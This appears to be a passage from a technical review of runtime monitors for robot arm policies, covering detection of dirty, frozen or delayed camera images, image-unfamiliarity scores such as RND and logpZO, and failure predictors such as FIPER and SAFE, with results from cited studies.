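Ma and colleagues' program filters out sudden changes in room lighting because they treat them as a nuisance. For a robot, such a change can be the hazard, as in the toy-cat trials where the lights went out. The robot's darkness check therefore has to run separately from the lighting filter, so that the filter can't cancel its alarms.

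### Why one limit does not fit every camera

A camera facing a cluttered shelf normally has a much higher sharpness score than one facing a bare floor. Lenses, sensors and lighting also differ, so a threshold that works on one camera can fail on another.

Ma and colleagues measured this with outdoor photographs from cameras in two places. They checked the second camera's images against reference images from the first, using three simple methods based on contrast, pixel differences and the distribution of brightness. All three wrongly flagged at least 97% of the normal images. The program's rule for covered lenses flagged less than 1% of normal images in every combination of cameras, but it detected only 28% to 39% of obstructed images when the reference came from the other camera.

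Ma and colleagues also trained part of a standard image network on labeled faults from one UHCTD camera. On later days from the same camera, the network detected 89% of the faulty frames and raised false alarms on 4.9% of the normal ones. But on a second camera, it detected no faults at any threshold that kept false alarms to 5%.

### NVIDIA's learned reference

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* learns what is normal for each camera. It is part of a safety system that uses cameras to detect people who come too close to moving equipment. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, SAIM receives the same video streams as the program that detects people, and scores every frame against that camera's reference.

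The monitor, SAIM, has two modes. In LEARN mode, it observes all cameras for a set period without raising alarms and records their normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and color as a reference. The installer runs this mode once, and again whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes. In ACTIVE mode, SAIM compares the live video with the reference and reports each camera as valid or invalid to another program, which passes the health status on within the safety system.

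SAIM flags blocked lenses, fog and condensation, loss of focus, abnormal brightness, contrast or color, lost streams, and corrupted video. NVIDIA also lists "out-of-distribution frames", meaning frames whose measured properties fall outside the camera's normal range, so a sharp, well-lit image of an object the robot has never seen could pass. NVIDIA does not list frozen video, and a frozen picture of a normal scene would match the reference in all five properties.

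At startup, SAIM marks every camera as invalid. A camera becomes valid only after a sustained run of healthy frames, so a robot that obeys the monitor can't start work with a covered lens. If SAIM fails to analyze a camera's stream, it also reports that camera as invalid.

SAIM also reports only faults that persist. NVIDIA's description of the monitor doesn't specify how long a fault must last or include detection or false-alarm rates, so an engineer would have to measure all three.

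### If the lens is dirty during learning

Any dirt on the lens in LEARN mode becomes part of the reference. Suppose a clean lens gives a sharpness score of 400, a greasy one gives 200, and the alarm sounds at half the reference value. After learning on the greasy lens, the monitor raises no alarm until sharpness falls to 100, a quarter of the clean-lens score. Starting every camera as invalid doesn't help, because frames from the greasy lens match the greasy reference and pass the check. Cleaning the lens later might cause an alarm, since the image no longer matches the reference.

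The learned reference therefore needs an independent check. By default, Ma and colleagues' program rejects images during its learning phase if their mean brightness is below 15 or their contrast is below 2. Those limits would catch a covered lens but probably not a film of grease. A stricter check is to clean the lens, photograph a printed test pattern from a fixed distance, and compare the photo's sharpness with that of photos from other cameras of the same model.

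A reference that updates itself can also come to include dirt that appears after installation. When Ma and colleagues updated the reference with every image, a lasting cover soon became part of it and the alarm stopped. They fixed this by excluding images that had triggered an alarm. Updating the reference still fails to catch slow soiling, so a fixed reference like SAIM's is better for that, as long as someone cleans the lens and then renews the reference when the scene changes.

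### Finding the dirt in the image

A smear of dirt in the corner of a robot's camera image may be harmless, but the same smear over the gripper can hide the object that the arm is about to grasp. Car engineers met this problem early because mud and rain reach a car's exterior cameras.

In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify the dirt in each 64 × 64-pixel tile of an image. They distinguished opaque dirt, which completely hides the scene, from transparent dirt, which blurs or distorts it but lets colors through. The result could trigger a lens washer or show which parts of the image were still usable. False alarms would waste water from the washer's small tank.

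The network found about 99% of the dirty tiles, but 29% to 41% of the tiles it flagged were clean. It often misclassified motion blur as transparent dirt. This is a concern for robot arms too, because a wrist camera's image blurs when the arm moves.

When Uřičář and colleagues classified whole images instead of tiles, the results again depended on the camera. A network trained only on the front and rear cameras classified 30% of the clean images from all four cameras as dirty. It had made almost no such errors on the front and rear cameras, so its error rate on clean images from the side cameras must have been about 60%. Training on all four cameras gave nearly perfect results, but the evaluation used about 64,000 images, four times as many as the test set contained, so it probably included training images.

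Uřičář and colleagues planned to release some of their images in a public collection called WoodScape. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that WoodScape had imprecise labels and data leakage, meaning that information from the test images had got into training. They also found that networks that classify every pixel locate dirt better than those that classify tiles.

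### Separating damage from unfamiliarity

Another way to find damaged images is to measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that this measure mixes image damage with unfamiliar scenes. An embedding largely reflects what is in the scene, so a clean picture of a new kitchen can lie farther from the training images than a badly blurred picture of the old one. The monitor then flags the clean picture and passes the blurred one.

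Their alternative is a small network, attached to an object detector, that groups images by damage instead of content. For each training example, they take two different clean photographs and damage both with the same random series of operations, such as blur followed by compression. Training pulls the two embeddings together and pushes away the embeddings of images with other kinds of damage. Because the photographs show different scenes, the network can match them mainly by their damage. To make the network sensitive to small differences, Becker and colleagues also cut out the middle of each damaged image, enlarge it, and train the network to separate this slightly coarser version from the uncropped one.

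They then average the embeddings of clean images to get a reference *μ*. The damage score of a new image with embedding *z* is

*S* = 1 − *z* · *μ*

Both vectors have length 1, so *S* is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of clean images.

Becker and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of everyday photographs, with types of damage that only partly matched those in training. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen damaged image scores as worse than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.50 by guessing.

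| Method | What it measures | Mildest damage | Worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of brightness values | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Familiarity | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbors | Familiarity | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| BRISQUE | Visible image quality | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | Damage | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Becker and colleagues' method | Damage | 0.89 | 0.97 |

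With thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images, the new method missed 26% of images with the mildest damage and 9% of those with the worst. The nearest-neighbor score missed 83% and 66%, respectively. The plain classifier also did far better than the familiarity scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on damaged images, and less from how the new method groups them.

These figures show that familiarity scores are poor at detecting damage. They are not a direct test of whether clean images of new scenes cause false alarms, because the clean and damaged images came from the same collection. Becker and colleagues came closer to testing this when they mixed everyday photographs with pictures taken from drones. Their method then scored 0.84 for the mildest damage and 0.96 for the worst, but they did not run the familiarity scores on that mixture.

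The method misses some degraded images that simple checks can catch. In one set of tests, it did no better than chance on the first four of five levels of darkening, or on the mildest level of Gaussian blur. Real weather was also harder to detect than artificial damage. For heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, and from 0.72 to 0.97 after training with artificial weather.

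Computing the damage score adds only 0.67 ms to the 4.87 ms that the object detector needs. Becker and colleagues found that damage that was easier to detect generally did more harm to object detection, but the score did not predict how much. This relation may not hold for a robot policy, and a new camera may require a new threshold.

### Lost, late and frozen frames

A frozen image of a normal scene passes every check described so far, but Suh and colleagues found that it can be more dangerous than a black image.

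A simple timer can detect a lost stream. At 30 frames per second, a new image should arrive every 33 ms, so the timer can raise an alarm after, say, 100 ms without one. To detect a repeated image, the monitor subtracts each frame from the one before. Sensor noise makes live images differ slightly even when nothing moves, so several differences of exactly zero suggest a freeze. The test isn't conclusive, because video compression can remove the noise and make live images of a still scene identical. A clock that the camera prints in the corner can also hide a freeze if its digits keep changing while the rest of the image is frozen.

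Delayed images still change from frame to frame, so detecting them requires a reliable record of when the camera took each one. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a mobile robot with an arm, warns that the time an image becomes available in the computer's memory may not be the time of exposure. If a network connection delays images by two seconds and the computer timestamps them on arrival, old images will appear current. The design measures the delay by filming an event whose time is known, such as a flash of light, and timing how long it takes to appear. If the camera and computer have separate clocks, the engineer also has to estimate the offset between them.

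*Zephyron* sets a maximum age for images and marks any result from an older image as stale. It also counts this maximum age as part of the delay before the robot stops. At 0.5 m/s, raising the maximum age by 100 ms adds 5 cm to the stopping distance.

### Comparing the image with the arm's movement

The sensors in a robot's joints also measure its motion. Suppose they show that the gripper has moved 5 cm in the last 100 ms. If 1 cm covers 8 pixels in the camera image, the gripper should have moved 40 pixels in the image. If it hasn't moved there at all, the image is probably frozen. If it is moving but stays 40 pixels behind its expected position, the video is about 100 ms late.

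Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *ActFovea*. It uses the joint positions and the camera's calibration to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and where the next actions should take it. It then locates the gripper in the actual image by its appearance and movement, and compares the position, direction and distance with its calculations. It also checks timestamps, looks for repeated images, and estimates any delay by matching the current image against recent ones.

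The monitor combines these comparisons into a risk score using a weighted average, then smooths the score over time so that a single odd frame has less effect. Fixed rules then determine the type of fault. For a short delay, ActFovea shifts the image to line up with the gripper's calculated position and checks the policy's new actions before the robot executes them. If the image stays frozen, ActFovea stops trying to recover and holds the arm still, sometimes after one small backward movement.

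Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with the policy π0, an earlier model from the makers of π0.5, on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks with 50 attempts each. When both cameras lagged three frames behind the joint sensors, π0's success rate fell from 92.6% to 76.2%, and ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. Without any disturbance, the success rate was about the same with or without the monitor, so false alarms rarely caused a task to fail.

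ActFovea reached what Yu and colleagues call a timely safe failure in all 2,000 attempts with frozen images. It executed an average of two small actions after detecting the freeze, compared with 259 for a version without the stopping function. The unprotected policy completed only 3% of the tasks, so stopping every time prevented few successes.

ActFovea's advantage over a simpler monitor is less clear for frozen images than for delayed ones. The simpler monitor used only the age of the images and whether they repeated. Yu and colleagues classified all of its frozen-image runs as unprotected failures because it never moved to a final stopped state. It did hold the arm still in 96.55% of its control decisions, but the robot could still act during the rest. With delayed images, the simpler monitor kept stopping the arm because the images were old, and no task succeeded.

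A stop counted as "timely" if it came within preset limits on detection time and number of actions. Yu and colleagues measured movement after detection, but to calculate a stopping distance, an engineer also needs the time from freeze to detection. That time probably depends on what the arm is doing. While the arm is still, live and frozen images look much the same, so comparing movement can't reveal a freeze until the arm moves.

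All these results come from simulation with one policy and a few fixed types of disturbance. The delay was always three frames, and the freeze always affected both cameras. ActFovea also raised success from 49.3% to 90.3% when a patch covered part of the image, but the patch was a fixed checkered pattern, which is much easier to identify and subtract than grease. On a real arm, a camera calibration error would shift the gripper's expected position and could look like a delay.

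## Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

To detect that a sharp image shows an unfamiliar scene, a monitor has to compare the image with the training images. Monitors usually compare embeddings rather than pixels, because moving the arm a few centimeters changes thousands of pixels.

The engineer chooses an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into an embedding, runs it on the training images or on images from successful runs, and stores the embeddings. While the robot works, the monitor embeds each new image with the same encoder and scores it by its distance from the stored embeddings. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

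### Two measures of distance

A nearest-neighbor score compares the new embedding *z* with the most similar stored embedding *z*<sub>i</sub>. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*z*) = 1 − max<sub>i</sub> (*z* · *z*<sub>i</sub>)/(‖*z*‖ ‖*z*<sub>i</sub>‖)

The score is 0 if the new embedding points in the same direction as a stored one, and 1 if the closest stored one is at a right angle to it. *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) uses cosine similarity to decide when a robot arm should ask a person for help. The printed formula takes the smallest similarity instead of the largest, which would flag an image for being unlike even one training image. This is probably a misprint, and the formula should use the largest.

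PCA-kmeans is faster than searching every stored embedding. It compresses the embeddings, groups them into clusters and measures the distance from a new image's embedding to the nearest cluster center.

The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how much each number in the embedding normally varies. If *μ* is the mean of the stored embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary and vary together, the distance is

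*d*(*z*) = √((*z* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*))

For example, an embedding might have just two numbers that vary independently around a mean of (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but (2, 0) has a score of √(2²/4) = 1 and (0, 2) has a score of √(2²/0.25) = 4. The point (0, 2) is much more unusual because the second number almost never strays 2 units from its mean in training, while the first often does.

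This distance assumes that the training images form a single cluster around their mean. If a robot trained in two kitchens, one number in the embedding might be about −10 in the first kitchen and +10 in the second. An image with a value of 0 would then sit at the mean and score 0, even though no training image had a value near 0. A nearest-neighbor score would flag this image as unfamiliar, and so would a *Gaussian mixture*, which fits several clusters instead of one.

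### Random network distillation

Instead of measuring a distance directly, *random network distillation* (RND) trains a network that is accurate only on familiar embeddings. It uses two small networks. The first, called the target, has random weights that never change, so it converts each embedding into numbers that have no meaning in themselves. The second, called the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for embeddings from successful runs. While the robot works, both networks process each new embedding, and the score is the distance between their outputs:

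*s*(*z*) = ‖*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)‖

where *g* is the target and *f* is the predictor.

Suppose the target computes *x*², and the predictor, trained only on values of *x* near 1, has learned the line 2*x* − 1, which fits closely there. At *x* = 1.05 their outputs differ by 0.0025. At *x* = 3 the target gives 9 and the predictor gives 5, a difference of 4. An unfamiliar input can still produce a small difference, but real networks output many numbers, so the target and predictor are unlikely to agree on all of them by chance.

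### The logpZO score

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score called logpZO. It uses *flow matching*, a method π0 also uses to generate actions, to train a network to turn observations into random noise. An observation *O* consists of the image embeddings and the robot's state, such as its gripper position.

In training, the program pairs each observation *O* with a random vector *Z* from a standard normal distribution. It then picks a point on the line between them, *O* + *s*(*Z* − *O*), with *s* between 0 and 1. The network *f* receives this point and *s*, and learns to output the direction *Z* − *O*.

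For a new observation, the monitor takes one full step in the direction that the network gives at *s* = 0:

*Ẑ* = *O* + *f*(*O*, 0)

The score is the squared length ‖*Ẑ*‖². Long vectors are improbable under a standard normal distribution, so a high score means the observation is probably unfamiliar. For example, the network might move a familiar observation (3, 1) by (−2.9, −1.2), to (0.1, −0.2), which scores 0.05. If it moves an unfamiliar observation (9, 1) by only (−5, −1), the result is (4, 0), which scores 16.

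Xu and colleagues describe *Ẑ* for a familiar observation as close to a random sample of noise. But if training pairs observations and noise independently, the best prediction at *s* = 0 is the average of the noise, which is zero. The score then measures how far the network's prediction is from zero, which makes it more like RND than its name suggests.

### Results with successful runs only

Xu and colleagues tested seven scores, including logpZO and RND, in FAIL-Detect, a system meant to detect runs in which the robot would fail at its task, whatever the cause. They trained the learned scores on successful demonstrations. They set the thresholds from successful rollouts using *conformal prediction*, which puts a proven upper limit on the false-alarm rate under stated assumptions.

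Simulated robots put a square nut on a rod, moved a can between bins, assembled a frame, and passed a hammer from one arm to another. A real two-armed Franka station folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, Xu and colleagues raised the simulated camera by 10 cm partway through a run, as if someone had bumped it. On the real robot, they crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or swapped the cleaning towel for a green one.

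They compared these scores with two earlier methods, PCA-kmeans and STAC. STAC samples 256 action plans at every step and checks whether successive plans agree.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect's best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An engineer can expect somewhat lower accuracy, because these averages use the best score in each condition, and in practice the engineer has to choose a score before seeing the results.

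logpZO was the most consistent score. In simulation, it ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, against ten for RND, nine for STAC and three for PCA-kmeans. On the real robot, it did so in nine of 12, against eight for RND and seven for PCA-kmeans. STAC was too slow to run on the real robot, taking 1.45 s per step compared with 0.04 s for logpZO. In simulation, its alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished.

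Several findings make FAIL-Detect less promising as a camera monitor. The learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images, and in those cases they could miss a smeared lens. Many alarms also coincided with the failure itself, for instance when the nut slipped from the gripper, which is too late to prevent it. On the real robot, thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes caused false alarms on nearly every successful run in unfamiliar ones. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new condition helped, but an engineer has no such runs when a lens gets dirty for the first time.

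*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found FAIL-Detect only moderately accurate. The probability that FAIL-Detect scored a randomly chosen abnormal moment higher than a normal one was 0.79 when the gripper failed to close, 0.67 when an object slipped, and 0.66 when the arm headed for the wrong compartment. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues criticize FAIL-Detect for joining image features and robot state into one list. Their monitor processes the two separately and follows the outlines of the objects in the task. It scored 0.93 on the same measure when the gripper failed to close. But it has to find those objects in the camera image, so a covered lens would remove its main input.

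### Choosing the encoder

A score can only reflect information that the encoder preserves. FAIL-Detect uses the policy's own encoder, so the embedding is already computed. This encoder may discard details that don't affect the robot's actions, such as the color of a wall. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) argues that anomalies in this embedding indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw image. But the monitor may miss the same things the policy misses. For example, if no training image showed a human hand beside the cup, the encoder may not have learned to represent one.

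A general encoder, trained on a large and varied collection of images, is more likely to register the hand, but also a new tablecloth that makes no difference to the robot.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared several general encoders on street images. It modeled the embeddings of familiar streets with a *normalizing flow*, a network that estimates how probable a new embedding is. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images the monitor missed when its threshold let 95% of familiar images pass. Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in words, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone.

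| Condition | Grounding DINO (SwinB) | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 88% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 70% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
| Artificial rain on the lens | 0% | 4% | 37% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 59% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 39% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 67% |

Fog and rain on the lens are the conditions here closest to blur, since both soften edges. Grounding DINO detected them well unless the fog was light, while DINOv2 missed most of the foggy images. This could affect robots because DINOv2 provides part of the visual information for OpenVLA, the policy that Mahato and Ren (2026) studied in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*.

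Keser and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbor score inside a network trained to label the roads, cars and people in street images, which is the closest thing in their study to using a policy's own encoder. The score missed 88% of images with dense fog and 94% of those with rain on the lens. GradNorm, another score from the same network, uses gradients, which show how strongly an image would change the network's weights in training. It missed only 6% of the fog images and 0% of the rain images. The fog evidently affected the network in a way that the nearest-neighbor distance didn't detect.

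The scoring method can matter as much as the encoder. With the same Grounding DINO encoder, average cosine similarity to the training images missed 83% of pictures with artificially inserted objects, while the normalizing flow missed 2%.

The best of these results are far better than those of Becker and colleagues, whose familiarity scores missed most damaged images. One likely reason is that street scenes resemble one another more than everyday photographs do, so fog stands out. A robot arm that always faces the same table should get results closer to those for street scenes. Its engineer can check this by blurring normal images by known amounts and comparing how much each encoder's score changes.

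### Unfamiliar images can be harmless

Mahato and Ren state the main objection to familiarity scores: an unusual image may be harmless, and a familiar one may precede a failure.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments show how much the first point depends on the task. They covered the table with a black cloth that had not appeared in training. A policy that swept up trash still worked, but one that put pens and markers in a cup could no longer grasp them. The difference was large, though each test had only ten runs per object. A general encoder would probably give the cloth similar unfamiliarity scores in both tasks, so no single threshold could be right for both.

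In FAIL-Detect's simulations, too, most runs still succeeded after the camera was bumped. One policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% on the can task, from 85% to 63% on the hammer task, and from 77% to 53% on the frame task. In all three tasks, a perfect detector of camera movement would have stopped more runs that were going to succeed than runs that were going to fail.

The second point is just as important. OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 simulated runs with unaltered images, compared with 83 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. A monitor looking for unfamiliar images would have had little to detect at the start of those 43 runs. The images may have become unfamiliar once the arm went off course, but by then the error had already happened. (Mahato and Ren also report no failures in 100 runs with altered colors. Since that is much better than with normal colors, something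 else probably differed between the two sets of runs.)

Familiarity does help somewhat in predicting errors. Keser and colleagues scored the familiarity of road images from India against a set of European street images, and measured how well a network's labels overlapped with the correct ones. The average overlap was 43.6% across all the images and 49.4% for the most familiar quarter. Discarding the other three-quarters therefore reduced the average error by only about a tenth.

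The type of damage also affects how well a change in the embedding predicts a change in the output. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) damaged road images and compared the shift in CLIP's embedding with the change in a hazard score. The two were closely linked for some types of damage, but the strength of the link varied greatly between types.

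### Requiring uncertain actions as well

One response to the objection is to raise an alarm only when the image is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, does this by applying RND to the policy's embeddings and measuring uncertainty from many action chunks sampled for the same image.

Measuring only how far the samples spread would be misleading. Suppose half the samples pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. Their variance is large, 100 cm², even though they form two clear plans. If the samples instead spread evenly over an 8 cm range, the variance is only about 5 cm², even though they form no clear plan.

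FIPER therefore uses *entropy*. It sorts the sampled positions into bins and calculates −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of samples in each bin. With bins 1 cm wide, the two clear plans give an entropy of 1 bit and the even spread gives 3 bits. FIPER calculates the entropy separately for each future time step and each dimension of movement, then adds the results.

It also sums each score over a sliding window of recent policy calls and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. In a comparison with fixed settings, judging each moment separately flagged most of the successful runs. The window greatly reduced these false alarms but made the warning slightly later.

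Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing the size of blocks, the shape of a T-shaped object, the position of a rope or the starting position of a chair. Training and calibration used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | STAC | RND alone | Entropy alone | FIPER |
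|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 56% | 67% | 48% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 75% | 69% | 66% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Pushing a T (simulated) | 58% | 55% | 71% | 55% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 65% | 65% | 67% | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 50% | 92% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 61% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 74% | 78% |

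FIPER has the highest average, but adding the familiarity score to entropy made almost no difference in the simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from the chair-pushing task. In each simulated task, at least one older method matched or beat FIPER.

Requiring both signals clearly reduced false alarms. With the thresholds used for the main results, FIPER flagged 91% of failed runs and passed 65% of successful ones, so it would still interrupt about one successful run in three. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, it caught every failure but passed only 5% of successful runs. The thresholds used for the main results also lack the proven limit on false alarms. With one threshold type that has this limit, FIPER passed 84% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that performed best across these same tasks, so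 performance on a new task could be worse.

Camera faults could expose a more basic weakness in FIPER, which raises no alarm when the policy is confidently wrong. A frozen image of a normal scene looks familiar, and Suh and colleagues found that a frozen wrist camera barely changed the direction of π0.5's commands for the first second. Neither of FIPER's signals would rise much in that case. A smeared lens might make the image look unfamiliar, but FIPER still wouldn't stop the robot if the policy's samples agreed with one another. None of FIPER's tests included a camera fault, so an engineer shouldn't let a low entropy score suppress an alarm from a blur or blockage check.

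FIPER's warnings also come too late for an emergency stop. On average, they came 30% of the way through the maximum task time (6 s into a 20 s task), even though most of the unfamiliar conditions were present from the start.

### Predicting the dangerous event itself

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) predict whether the machine is about to break a safety rule, rather than measuring familiarity. They illustrate why with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Changing gravity or the pole's length or mass often produced movements very unlike those in training, but in many of these cases the controller kept the pole upright.

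One monitor uses a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. It calculates a safety margin by subtracting the required clearance from the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. If a model car needs 0.30 m of clearance and its closest predicted approach is 0.50 m, the margin is 0.20 m. The monitor raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an error allowance, which is based on how much its recent predictions overestimated safety. In this example, an allowance of 0.25 m would trigger the alarm. An adaptive form of conformal prediction adjusts the allowance as conditions change.

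The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly. Additional prediction networks train on these cases, and the monitor chooses among the networks based on which conditions the current movement resembles.

Lin and colleagues tested this in simulation with a model car in a hallway and a race car in traffic. Each cell in the table gives the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of its alarms that were correct.

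| Unfamiliar condition | Prediction alone | With error allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Model car, strong lidar noise | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other cars | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The full method predicted nearly all violations, on average almost the full five steps ahead. But the best results came after retraining on runs in the same kind of unfamiliar condition. Without retraining, the monitor missed 44% of the violations when lidar rays were missing. False alarms remained common, and about two in five of the race car's alarms were wrong. The mathematical guarantee covers the average over a long period, and accuracy could drop suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

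Applying this method to a robot with a failed camera is harder than the table suggests. Removing lidar rays impaired the car's controller, but the monitor still received the car's exact position and a perfect map of the obstacles. A robot that locates objects by camera can't do so when the lens is covered. Its joint sensors still report where the arm is, so a monitor with a stored map could predict a collision with the tabletop, but not with a cup or a hand that only the camera can locate. The image checks therefore still have to run alongside the monitor.

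## Predicting failure from recorded robot runs

Most unfamiliarity scores are trained only on successful runs, so they can't distinguish a harmless change from one that makes the robot fail. A *failure predictor* is also trained on failed runs. With enough examples, it could ignore a new tablecloth and still react to the slight drift that usually ends with a dropped cup.

To build a failure monitor, engineers run the policy many times, save some of its internal values at each call, and label each run as a success or a failure. They train a small network to turn the saved values into a failure score, then use other successful runs to set an alarm threshold. While the robot works, the monitor updates the score after each policy call and raises an alarm if the score crosses the threshold.

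### SAFE

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) applied this method to VLAs in *SAFE*. They wanted a single detector that would work for many tasks, including ones that weren't in its training data.

The last layer of a VLA produces lists of numbers, called *features*, that the policy then converts into movements. They combine information from the images, the instruction and the robot's state. A policy such as π0 produces many lists per call, so SAFE merges them into one, for example by averaging.

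Gu and colleagues plotted the features of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as a series of symbols called tokens. In simulation, failing runs from different tasks gathered in the same region of the plot. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. This may be partly because π0-FAST tends to fail in the same way whatever the task, with its actions becoming unstable and the arm swinging out of the camera's view. On a real Franka arm, where the tasks were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation between failing and successful runs.

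SAFE has two versions. In SAFE-MLP, a network turns the features at each step into a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>t</sub>

Training minimizes the sum of *t* − *s*<sub>t</sub> over the steps of failed rollouts and the sum of *s*<sub>t</sub> over the steps of successful ones. Suppose the network outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in a three-step rollout, so the scores *s*<sub>t</sub> are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the rollout failed, the sum is 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.5, and training pushes all three outputs toward 1. If it succeeded, the sum is 0.2 + 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.5, and training pushes them toward 0.

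SAFE-LSTM uses a network that carries information from one step to the next. Its score is between 0 and 1, and the penalty at each step is −log *s*<sub>t</sub> for a failed rollout and −log(1 − *s*<sub>t</sub>) for a successful one. Both versions are small enough to train in under a minute.

For the real-robot test, Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a lid on a pot. They held back three randomly chosen tasks as "unseen" and repeated the experiment with different choices. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one; guessing would give 0.50. The simulation columns are averages over four combinations of policy and task collection.

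| Method | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real arm, seen tasks | Real arm, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Gu and colleagues also gave the last three methods the failed runs. Each method's score is the distance of the new features from successful runs minus their distance from failed runs. In simulation, this simple nearest-neighbor comparison matched the trained networks on seen tasks.

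The last column matters most to an engineer who wants to use SAFE on a new task without recording any failures. SAFE-MLP has the best score of the five methods there, at 0.64, but this is closer to chance than to its score on seen tasks. In three of the five settings, false alarms on unseen tasks also exceeded the rate for which Gu and colleagues had set the alarm threshold.

With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step. The arm has hardly moved by then, so the score probably reflects how difficult the task or the starting layout is for the policy. Such a warning could be useful before work starts, but it is little evidence that the monitor would react to a lens that gets dirty halfway through a run.

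### Most failed runs start well

If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training labels the whole rollout as failed, including the good grasp. To estimate how common this problem is, Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, had the AI model GPT-5.2 watch videos of failed simulated runs and mark when each one went wrong. On average, this was 40% of the way through for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, so nearly half the steps in the failed runs had the wrong label.

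Four researchers agreed with 91% of GPT-5.2's marks in a sample of 76 runs. They saw its answer before judging, which may have raised the agreement.

Labeling every step by hand would be slow, so Park and colleagues' detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from whole-run labels in a different way. It compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

penalty = max(0, *m* − highest score in failed run + highest score in successful run)

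Here *m* is the desired gap. With *m* = 1 and a highest score of 0.7 in the failed run and 0.4 in the successful one, the penalty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training can reduce it by raising the highest score in the failed run or lowering the highest score in the successful one. The rest of the failed run doesn't affect this penalty, so the network can give the good grasp a low score.

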